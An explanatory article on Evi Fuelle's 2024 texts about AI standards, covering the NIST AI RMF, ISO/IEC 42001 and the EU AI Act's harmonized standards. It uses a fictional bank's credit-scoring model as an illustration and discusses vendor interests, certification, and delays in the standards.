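# Evi Fuelle on AI technical standards: the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and EU harmonized standards

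## Who is Evi Fuelle, and which standards does she write about?

Evi Fuelle is an AI policy specialist who works on how companies can put AI laws and voluntary guidance into practice. She is global AI policy lead at Scale AI. Before that she was global policy director at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software for keeping track of an organization's AI systems, their risks and the rules that apply to them. In 2024, while at Credo AI, she wrote or helped to write a few short texts on technical standards for AI. They cover the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF); ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organization manages its AI; and the harmonized standards that European bodies are drafting to accompany the EU's 2024 AI Act.

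A technical standard is an agreed written description of what a product, service or process should be like. Gamboa (2024), in *What Are AI Standards?*, a post to which Fuelle contributed, describes standards as a common language for minimum expectations. Manufacturing and health care have long relied on them, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, has published more than 25,000. AI is a newer and harder case. The AI Act, for instance, requires some systems to be accurate and to allow for human oversight, but it does not specify how accurate they must be or what an overseer must be able to do. Gamboa writes that EU lawmakers deliberately kept the requirements general and left the operational detail to standards, which are often easier to update than legislation.

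### A career on both sides of the Atlantic

Fuelle studied international affairs at James Madison University in Virginia, then earned a master's degree in EU policy studies that the university offers with the European University Institute in Fiesole, Italy. The earliest jobs listed in *Evi Fuelle*, her speaker profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), are in trade. She worked on trade agreements at the Trans-Atlantic Business Council, then at the US Department of Commerce in the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, which coordinates federal help for exporters. From 2015 to 2019 she was at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies. There she worked on cybersecurity and privacy and launched the association's first working group on AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Evi Fuelle*.

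In 2019 she moved to the EU's Delegation to the United States, in effect its embassy in Washington, where she advised on digital economy policy until 2022. Her work covered the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. It also covered the EU-US Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data across the Atlantic that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020.

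Fuelle then led the policy team at Credo AI. She was still signing as its global policy director in April 2025, so she moved to Scale AI after that. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), the company's chief executive describes its AI applications for large enterprises and governments and its work with the leading AI laboratories. Fuelle is also a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. OECD's *Evi Fuelle* lists her as a business member of the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. She founded Café Transatlantique, a network of more than 100 women in transatlantic technology policy, according to BBB National Programs' *Evi Fuelle*.

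Fuelle has worked for American exporters, for the technology industry and for the EU while it was writing its AI law. A technical requirement that protects the public in one market is a cost to exporters in another, and standards are a common place to look for a compromise. Her career probably helps explain why the texts with her name on them treat recognition across borders as a large part of what standards are for. Her biographies show experience of trade negotiation, of legislation and of companies trying to comply, but mention no seat on a committee that drafts standards. She writes about standards mostly from the point of view of the people who have to use them.

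### What she has written on standards

Her record on the subject is small, and her part in it varies from text to text. Four items from 2024 make up most of it:

- 4 April 2024, author. Fuelle (2024), in *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024*, reports on a conference in Washington. She had spoken there on a panel about putting the NIST AI RMF and other frameworks to work, together with Reva Schwartz of NIST, Ashley Casovan of the IAPP and the consultant Chloe Autio. The byline is hers alone, but the post refers to her in the third person and reads like company news.
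- 22 April 2024, contributor. *What Are AI Standards?* has one author, Lucía Gamboa, and lists Fuelle as a contributor. It covers all three instruments for a business reader.
- 28 June 2024, one of four co-authors. Gamboa, Fuelle and colleagues (2024), in *AI Standards Deep-Dive*, distinguish organizational-level standards, about how an organization governs its AI as a whole, from product-level standards, about how an individual AI system is designed, tested and documented. The other two authors are Patrick McAndrew and Hadassah Drukarch, and Credo AI produced the piece with the Responsible AI Institute, a membership organization.
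- July 2024, interviewee. Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024) has her answering four questions in her own words. She describes her job as carrying knowledge in two directions: she tells policymakers what works inside companies, and she tells companies which risks worry policymakers. Of the three instruments' makers she mentions only NIST, once, as a source for Credo AI's library of risks and controls.

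The differences in credit matter because the boldest claim about standards, that their "greatest value to businesses" comes from global interoperability, is in the post that Gamboa wrote. (Interoperability here means that work done under one jurisdiction's standards or rules counts under another's.) As a contributor, Fuelle may have supplied the argument or only read a draft, so it is fair to say that she put her name to the claim, but not that the words are hers.

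The idea that standards define "what good looks like" can be traced to Fuelle with more confidence. Gamboa's post says that the harmonized standards determine this, and in the interview three months later Fuelle used the same phrase for the problem Credo AI had been working on since 2020. She used a version of it again before American state legislators that year. NCSL's *Balancing Act* (2024), an article from the National Conference of State Legislatures, quotes her as saying that businesses need standards and guardrails so that they can say they have met "the criteria for what good AI looks like". She told the legislators that this would especially help small and medium-sized companies by letting them know the rules of play. The phrase may have been a common one at Credo AI, but she used it twice when speaking for herself, and it captures the core of her case, which is that a company cannot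 show it has behaved responsibly until somebody has written down what that would consist of.

There is little evidence of Fuelle writing about these instruments after 2024. She co-signed the foreword to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), published jointly by IAPP and Credo AI. According to the report's unsigned conclusion, standards and benchmarks developed jointly by academics, industry practitioners and standard-setting bodies "will be paramount". This endorsement is general, and the report does not discuss the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or the harmonized standards. In September 2026, she and Ryan Pan published an article on whether testing and evaluation can keep up with frontier AI. According to its summary in the Atlantic Council's *Digital Policy* listing, the United States needs a national "AI assurance ecosystem" for checking AI systems and vouching for them. The Atlantic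 Council also lists Bloomberg Law, Fast Company, Built In, TechTarget and Semafor among the publications that have quoted her, but does not give the subjects.

Fuelle's traceable statements on the three instruments therefore date from 2024, when she worked for Credo AI. They are not evidence of her views on them at the end of 2026, or of Scale AI's position.

### Credo AI's commercial interest

Credo AI makes money when companies adopt the frameworks that these texts recommend. It advertises ready-made "policy packs" for the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 on its website (*The AI Governance Platform Trusted by the Fortune 500*), and it also sells advisory services. It was offering a product for EU AI Act readiness while the Act was still "expected". In March 2024, the week the European Parliament voted on the Act, Credo AI (2024) announced new compliance features and cited the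 vote as the occasion. Fuelle's conference post followed about three weeks later.

Both April posts end with a sales offer. Fuelle invites readers to contact Credo AI's experts to begin implementing the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, and Gamboa's post ends similarly. The June text ends instead with descriptions of the two organizations behind it. The Responsible AI Institute has its own interest, since it provides assessments and certifications to its members, including Credo AI. Fuelle's career is also part of the marketing, in a sense, because Credo AI's *Our Ethos* advertises staff with experience at the European Commission, technology trade associations and the US Department of Commerce, a background close to hers.

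None of this makes the claims false. A vendor that spends its days with companies trying to comply may know better than most outsiders where they get stuck, and the difficulty is real enough. In the IAPP's 2024 survey of more than 670 people, which supplied the data for the 2025 report, 49% named poor understanding of compliance obligations inside their organization as an obstacle to AI governance. (Credo AI co-published that report too, but the IAPP ran the survey.)

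A seller of compliance software gains if readers believe that they should start now, that the existing frameworks will carry over to laws not yet in force, and that one effort will serve many markets, so these claims deserve the closest scrutiny. In the post, Gamboa writes that companies that plan to sell in the EU "don't have to wait" for the European standards, and offers Credo AI's help in the next sentence. The advice may well be sound, but that depends on how much of the work done under ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF counts toward the AI Act, which anyone can check against the documents themselves.

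The texts also contain statements that would not obviously help a salesperson. Gamboa and colleagues say plainly that the EU's harmonized standards are voluntary, and that existing international standards leave gaps, for example in how to measure risk and how to test a system. A vendor could also make money by filling those gaps, so these statements are only modest evidence of candor, but they are some evidence that the posts are not pure advertising.

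### The three instruments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, first published the AI RMF in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for finding and managing the risks of AI, and Gamboa's post stresses that it is not tied to any particular industry, use or law. NIST does not issue certificates for following it, although Fuelle's April post reports that governments and industry were "exploring certification programs" based on it. The framework has legal force only where a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

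Whether the NIST AI RMF is a "standard" depends on how strictly one uses the word. Fuelle's April post calls it a technical standard, and puts the White House AI Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration, under the same heading. The June text more carefully says that NIST is "not strictly a standards setting body" and describes it as a convener whose frameworks feed into standards that others write. That description is better, and it also fits NIST's more recent *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which covers systems that act autonomously. The initiative aims to facilitate industry-led standards through technical meetings and gap analyses. The looser usage is common in business writing and does little harm unless readers mistakenly conclude that they must pass a test.

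ISO/IEC 42001, published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a standard in the strict sense. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews through which an organization governs its AI. It is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organization meets its requirements. The certificate covers the organization, not any single AI product. Certification was not yet fully in place in April 2024, when Gamboa wrote that the standard could "eventually" be certified. The June text listed ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out requirements for the audits, among the standards that ISO had yet to publish. A certificate may matter to customers, but it has no general legal effect and does not by itself show that a company complies with the AI Act.

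The harmonized standards differ from both because they support a law. The European Commission requests them, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts them. The committee is fairly large. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that 146 of the committee's members and observers answered a survey on participation in spring 2025. JTC 21 also cooperates with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, so the European and international efforts are not entirely separate. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and AI providers' quality management systems.

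These standards mainly support the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. A company may choose not to follow them and prove its compliance another way. If it does follow a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not depend on a certificate like those issued for ISO/IEC 42001. The Act has its own procedure, the conformity assessment, which many providers carry out themselves and some must take to an outside body.

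## How does she advise companies to use the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001?

The advice in the 2024 texts is to start with existing frameworks and work toward complying with the law. In her own post, Fuelle writes that a company can use the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 to "begin to implement comprehensive risk management" and so prepare for laws such as the EU AI Act. She warns that "implementation takes time", which is a reason to start early. Gamboa's post is more specific, making good record-keeping the first step and treating ISO/IEC 42001 as a "building block" toward sector-specific and EU standards. She argues that early work on risk management, technical documentation and human oversight should not go to waste, because the new laws and standards all call for them.

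Record-keeping is the safest part of this advice, because a company that doesn't know which AI systems it runs or who approved them will struggle to meet whatever a regulator ends up requiring. The 2025 report from IAPP and Credo AI, to which Fuelle contributed, similarly advises companies to make an inventory of AI systems, check new ones against known risks, and add AI questions to existing privacy assessments. It also claims that anything a company puts in place today "only eases future compliance and governance efforts". That is too strong, because a company can spend a year building its tests around a measure that a later rule does not accept.

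Fuelle keeps coming back to the problem of defining "what good looks like", and it underlies her advice. The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 solve part of it by setting out what a company should decide and record. ISO/IEC 42001 also specifies some of the people who must approve the result. Neither contains a figure for how accurate or fair a particular system must be.

### A credit-scoring model under the NIST AI RMF

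Suppose that a bank wants a model to predict which applicants for personal loans will repay. (This is an illustration: the bank, the model and all the figures are fictional.)

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern applies across the whole organization, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a specific system at a specific stage of its life. At the bank, they might go like this:

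- Govern: The bank decides who answers for its AI systems, how much risk it will accept and who can stop a model from going live. These arrangements cover all its models.
- Map: The team writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. Young applicants may look riskier than they are because they have short credit histories. Staff may also start using the score for something else, such as credit card limits.
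- Measure: The team chooses tests and runs them on past loans whose outcome the bank knows. The model would have turned away 8% of all the borrowers who repaid, but 15% of those under 25.
- Manage: The bank decides what to do about the gap. It could retrain the model, send some rejections to a loan officer or drop the project. If it goes ahead, it keeps watching the model, because a recession could make the old data a poor guide.

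To help with the measuring, NIST lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. These can conflict. For example, the bank might score young people more accurately if it collected more data about their spending, but they would have less privacy.

The framework does not determine whether a gap of seven percentage points is acceptable, though lending law may. NIST wrote the framework for every sector and use, so it could hardly include a limit for consumer loans. The bank could work through all four functions conscientiously and still leave the gap in place, recording its reasons.

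### The same model under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, but as requirements. ISO (2023) describes its method as Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which an organization plans its controls, puts them into practice, checks whether they work and corrects what does not. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), which is identical to the international text, shows what this would involve for the bank.

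The bank must first have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Suppose it decides that the wrongful rejection rate for any age group may exceed the overall rate by at most five points. Its risk assessment must then consider the possible consequences for the bank, for individuals and for society, and, where applicable, how likely they are. The bank must also design the assessment so that repeating it gives consistent and comparable results. The seven-point gap exceeds the bank's limit, so the bank must treat the risk.

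Risk treatment means choosing a remedy and the controls to carry it out. A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it. The bank compares its choices with the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, which cover areas such as data quality, event logs and how staff report concerns. It does not have to use them all. If it buys the model from a supplier, it may be able to leave out some development controls. It can also add its own, such as a loan officer's review of every rejected applicant under 25. It must record and justify its choices in a "statement of applicability", and the designated managers must approve both the plan and whatever risk remains.

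The bank also needs an impact assessment, which concentrates on people outside the bank. If the bank wrongly rejects an applicant, it loses a little interest, but the applicant may have to go without a car needed for work. The assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the bank must take its results into account in the risk assessment. The bank could do the impact assessment first, since the clauses don't have to be followed in order.

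After that the cycle repeats. The bank must reassess risks and impacts at planned intervals and when significant changes come up. Internal auditors check whether it is following the standard and its own rules, and top management reviews the whole system. If an audit finds loan officers skipping the extra reviews, the bank must deal with the lapse, look for its cause, check whether it is happening elsewhere and keep evidence of what it did.

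This is much stricter than the NIST AI RMF about process but hardly more definite about the outcome. A second bank could set its limit at ten points, find the same gap acceptable and still conform, as long as it had considered the law and documented its reasoning. So in practice the company decides much of "what good looks like". Gamboa and colleagues seem to recognize the problem, since they tell companies to adopt standards for individual systems as well as for the organization.

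### Why companies find this hard

Credo AI, in a post on the NIST AI RMF that cannot be credited to Fuelle personally, describes four obstacles that it has met while working with companies:

- Roles are unclear. The framework requires many different skills, and companies struggle to work out who should do which part, especially small ones without specialists.
- There is little guidance for specific uses. Applying such general text to one system takes "a significant degree of interpretation".
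- Expertise is scarce. A company needs people who know the industry and people who know responsible AI.
- Templates are missing. A program manager who has to describe a system's "sociotechnical" risks, meaning those that come from how people and institutions use it, may have no idea what a good answer looks like.

Credo AI's remedy is a version of the framework tailored to each use, with suggested risks and ways to measure them. It gives credit risk as an example, arguing that different lenders are likely to face similar risks. This seems right, since a list of known problems with credit models would save the fictional bank a lot of time.

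Credo AI sells products for each of these obstacles, so independent support is useful, and the IAPP's 2024 survey provides a little. Among the difficulties in reporting on AI governance, 61% of respondents named a lack of tangible metrics, which is close to the problem Fuelle describes, and 44% named the lack of a clear mandate. A shortage of qualified professionals was a problem for 31% (the figure in the report's summary is 23.5%). Smaller organizations, with annual revenue under $100 million, made up 20% of the sample but 39% of those not working on AI governance.

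The survey is better evidence for the diagnosis than for buying software. In one of the report's case studies, Boston Consulting Group compared commercial tools, found none that met its needs and built its own, which smaller firms may not be able to do.

### What a certificate shows

In April 2024, Fuelle spoke on an IAPP panel titled "Lessons Learned: Operationalizing NIST's AI RMF and Other Governance Frameworks". In her conference post, she notes that governments and companies are interested in certifying adherence to the NIST AI RMF, and mentions lessons from existing certification programs without identifying any.

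The remark is cautious and may well have been accurate, but it blurs the difference between NIST's guidance and a certifier's criteria. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and organizations can apply it to varying degrees. Anyone who wants to certify a company against it must first decide which parts are compulsory and what counts as enough evidence. Two certifiers could decide differently, so a customer would have to read each one's criteria to know what its certificate meant. The Responsible AI Institute, for example, offers private assessments of this general kind, which it describes as "closely aligned with global standards and emerging regulations". A certificate from such a program is evidence that a company met the program's criteria, which may be good ones, but it is not a judgment by NIST.

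ISO/IEC 42001 suits auditing much better. An auditor can ask the bank for its risk criteria, statement of applicability, impact assessment and management review minutes, and confirm whether each exists. The auditor can then look for signs that people follow the procedures, for instance by checking whether loan officers reviewed the rejected applicants.

A certificate therefore gives a customer reason to think that the bank has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks regularly and corrects its mistakes. This is useful because an organization without these habits is less likely to notice when a model goes wrong. But the customer would not know how often the credit model rejects people who would have repaid, whether five points was a sensible limit, or how the model has performed since the last audit. The customer might not even know whether the certificate covers the credit model, because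 an organization can choose to include only part of its business in its management system.

The quality of the audit matters too. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes certification of AI management systems as a new market that needs specific rules on the competence of certifiers' staff. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, provides those rules. It also covers conflicts of interest, audit length, surveillance after the first certificate, renewal, and grounds for suspending or withdrawing a certificate (ISO, 2025). These rules should make certificates more comparable, but certification still doesn't test models. AI products are certified under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although ISO (2025) notes that a product scheme can use ISO/IEC 42006.

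### Revisions and adoption up to 2026

In June 2024, Gamboa, Fuelle and their co-authors were waiting for two ISO standards, ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessments. Both came out in 2025, so a company that starts on ISO/IEC 42001 today has more help than one that followed the advice in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, with a national edition in iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), but that does not by itself make it a harmonized standard under the AI Act.

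The NIST AI RMF is less settled because NIST is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. (ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires an organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.) It is unclear whether the revision will change the fairness guidance that the fictional bank relied on. Since the framework is voluntary, a company can keep using its existing process, but it should expect to revisit any documents that cite the old text.

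NIST has been adding profiles that adapt the framework to particular technologies or settings, which partly address Credo AI's complaint about specific uses. It released a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. KPMG describes a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, which NIST intends companies to use alongside the AI RMF. None of the three is specifically about lending.

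It is hard to say how many companies have taken the advice. In the IAPP survey, 77% of respondents said their organizations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those not yet using AI. This is the best figure available, but it dates from spring 2024, and people who answer a privacy association's governance survey probably work at more careful organizations than most. It also covers AI governance in general, so it does not measure adoption of the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

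For ISO/IEC 42001 there are at least some prominent examples. Bright Defense's *EU AI Act Pushes ISO/IEC 42001 Into AI Compliance Planning*, a vendor's article, lists certification announcements by Amazon Web Services in November 2024 for four services, by the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, and by Microsoft in July 2025 for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The Amazon and Anthropic announcements came before the special rules for auditors existed. Announcements that name products can also mislead, because the auditor certified the management system behind the products. These companies are also among the best-resourced technology companies in the world, so their certificates are little evidence of how a medium-sized bank would cope.

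## Why does the EU AI Act need standards beyond ISO/IEC 42001?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the fictional bank sets its own limit for wrongful rejections, and an auditor checks that it followed a proper process. The EU AI Act, however, treats the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a bank that builds such a model must make sure that the model itself meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

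In a June 2024 article, Gamboa and colleagues, including Fuelle, argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is an organizational-level standard, whereas the AI Act is a "horizontal, product-oriented regulation", meaning that it regulates AI systems as products, whatever the sector. They therefore expected the harmonized standards to concern products, follow the product's lifecycle, use the Act's own definition of risk and be "sufficiently prescriptive with clear requirements".

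They compare product-level AI standards to ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 identifies the hazards of a particular device, such as an insulin pump, and estimates how likely each is to hurt someone and how badly. It then reduces the risks and keeps monitoring the pump after it goes on sale. The comparison is a good one because the Act is also concerned with harm that a specific product may do to people. But ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The manufacturer has to set and defend its own criteria, much as the bank does under ISO/IEC 42001, so a product-level standard can still leave much of the judgment to the company.

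### The ten requested subjects

The division between organizations and products fits most of the article's own list of what the European Commission requested. Eight of the ten subjects concern an AI system or what goes into it: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record-keeping through logs, transparency for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management by the companies that provide AI systems, including monitoring after a system is on the market, and conformity assessment, which partly concerns the competence of the people who do the checking. (The article speaks of ten standards, but these are ten subjects. By late 2024 JTC 21 had listed 37 separate activities in support of the Act.)

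ISO/IEC 42001's focus on organizations rather than products does not fully explain why the EU needed other standards. The first harmonized standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, also deals largely with how an organization runs itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering a quality management system "for organizations that provide AI systems". If the EU had only lacked standards for products, it could have used ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management.

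### Risks to the organization and risks to people

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management, and found it unsuitable. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" between the two in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

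According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization that uses AI. The Act instead protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank that wrongly rejects an applicant can harm that person while hardly threatening its own objectives.

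This description is slightly harsh, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require the bank to assess the consequences for individuals and society. But the standard lets the bank decide how much weight to give those consequences, and under the Act they are supposed to come first.

The brief gives other reasons. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, which rules out the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. Existing work on data does not tie data quality closely enough to the risks that a given system poses. Many modern systems, including those based on generative AI, fall outside existing international standards, and work on threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, is mostly guidance. But the brief also identifies some clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 that a European standard could refer to, so the work a company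 has done to adopt it is still useful.

Gamboa and colleagues' view was close to the official one. The Commission's AI Office had indicated in May 2024, a month before their article, that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Act's definition of risk was the better reason for further standards, but they mention it in one item of a list and give most of their space to organizations and products.

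They may also have expected too much precision. Product-level standards, they write, may require systems to meet "specified performance metrics and accuracy thresholds". The Joint Research Centre thinks it may be impossible to prescribe these for every high-risk system. It wants standards to make the provider show that the metrics and thresholds it has chosen are suitable and work. The bank would probably still have to choose its own limit for the gap between age groups, but it would need evidence that the limit protects applicants. This would be a real improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, although it is less than "what good looks like" seems to promise. (The brief gives its authors' views on what the standards should contain, and the finished texts may differ.)

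### From request to presumption of conformity

The AI Act sets the requirements, and a harmonized standard acquires legal effect in several steps. EN 18286 is the only one for the Act that has been through them all:

1. Request. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025.
2. Drafting. Experts appointed through national standards bodies write the text in JTC 21. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law but neither draft nor vote.
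3. Public enquiry and vote. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the members of CEN and CENELEC then vote. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), and the members approved the standard in June 2026.
4. Assessment. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests.
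5. Citation. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The decision citing EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.
6. Presumption of conformity. From then on, the burden of proof is on the authorities. If they think that a provider that follows the standard falls short of the requirements it covers, they have to prove it.

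The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Each cited standard has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, which shows what the presumption covers. If the bank follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that it has the quality management system the Act requires, but nothing about the accuracy of the credit model or the quality of its data, because the standards on those subjects are not ready.

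### Voluntary in law, hard to avoid in practice

Harmonized standards are legally voluntary, as the June 2024 article says. Gamboa's April 2024 reference to "forthcoming mandated EU AI Act standards" seems to contradict this. The wording may come from EU jargon, in which a "mandated" standard is one the Commission has requested, "mandate" being an older name for such a request. A business reader would probably take it to mean "compulsory".

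Complying with the Act without the harmonized standards is hard in practice, because a provider must work out for itself what a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for its product, and then persuade an authority that it is right. For some biometric systems, Article 43 lets a provider assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonized standards; otherwise it must go to an outside body.

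If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" instead, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, however, the Commission said it was not planning any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies interpret the law but would not shift the burden of proof.

The EU postponed the law when the standards were late, which is the best evidence of how much companies depend on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that the delay in standards helped make the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". If most companies could easily have proved compliance another way, the missing standards would have been a much weaker reason for postponement. A large company with many lawyers and engineers may manage without standards, but it is hard to see how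 a small one would.

### General-purpose AI

The June article also suggests that the standards a company needs will depend partly on its "use of general purpose AI", meaning models that can do many tasks, such as large language models. However, the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and excludes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for those models.

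Developers of such models have a voluntary code of practice instead. In its FAQ on standardization, the European Commission describes the code as a similar practical tool but says that only harmonized standards bring a presumption of conformity.

The article is partly right, because the Joint Research Centre expects the standards to apply to high-risk systems that include a general-purpose model. If the bank built its credit scorer on another company's language model, the standards would be relevant to the scorer, and the model's developer would have separate duties under the Act.

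### Late standards and a postponed law

Both 2024 texts told companies to expect the standards by the end of 2025. Almost every date they relied on has slipped:

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts ready for public comment | December 2024 | The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025 |
| Standards bodies complete the Commission's request | April 2025 | They missed this deadline and a later one in August 2025 |
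| Standards available to companies | December 2025 | EN 18286 came out in July 2026; the others were still in development in October 2026 |
| Rules apply to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Now 2 December 2027 |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Now 2 August 2028 |

The paper reported the official timetable accurately, but there were warning signs of delay. The Joint Research Centre wrote in 2024 that work was already slower than expected because the experts had trouble agreeing on what each standard should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's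 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

Companies need time to implement a standard after it is published, so even the new dates may be tight. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) studied the cost and time this takes, drawing on 23 interviews. A sample of that size is better for identifying what companies struggle with than for estimating how many of them do.

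Some companies have longer to comply than the table suggests. If the bank puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the bank later makes a significant change to the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

In this case, changing the law took less time than finishing a standard, although Gamboa argues that standards are often easier to update than laws. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in the Official Journal by 24 July 2026, about eight months later. EN 18286 took more than eleven months from the start of its public enquiry to its citation, not counting the years of drafting.

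The comparison is a little unfair because Gamboa was writing about updates, which should be easier than a first edition, and lawmakers were in an unusual hurry, with the original deadline a few weeks away. Nobody has yet revised a harmonized standard for the AI Act, so her claim hasn't been tested directly. But the Commission would have to assess and cite a revised standard before it could give a presumption of conformity. Her claim may hold for small technical changes, but it is doubtful that standards can keep pace with AI when the first of them took more than three years from request to citation.

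### Who writes the standards

Neither 2024 text discusses who sits on the drafting committee. Membership matters more here than it would for standards on things like plug sizes, because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Deciding how much worse a credit model may treat the young than the old, for example, is partly a political question. Answering questions from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might appear to be a new challenge, and pointed to its demands that the process be inclusive and draw on expertise in fundamental rights.

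In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public, and consultants to disclose their clients. It also argued that the process must meet the EU's own standards of openness, because the EU's highest court treats cited standards as part of EU law.

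The Commission replied that drafting the standards requires industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also cited the spring 2025 survey of JTC 21, in which civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is only weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a count of people does not show who does most of the writing. Outsiders cannot check, because even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

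There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives the two bodies an average of €1.65 million and €1.37 million a year respectively for their work on standards of all kinds.

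CEN and CENELEC wrote their own reply, which the Commission attached to its answer. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but every draft standard goes to a public enquiry. They say they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. This is a reasonable answer on publicity, but it doesn't address the charge that large companies dominate.

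The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 mostly favored the Commission. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and finds that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made suggestions for doing so. Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle how much influence large companies have in JTC 21.

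Most of the standards are unfinished, so companies and campaigners can still influence them by applying to a national standards body to join the work or by commenting on drafts. Both take time and expertise, which large companies can spare more easily.

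## Can common standards let a company meet the rules of several jurisdictions?

The EU's decision to write its own standards fits poorly with the boldest claim in the 2024 texts, that standards are most valuable to businesses because they work across borders. Gamboa explains this value mainly in terms of trust, arguing that customers can rely on a product from anywhere if its makers followed the same basic principles, and that a business can be fairly certain regulators will consider its design process "safe".

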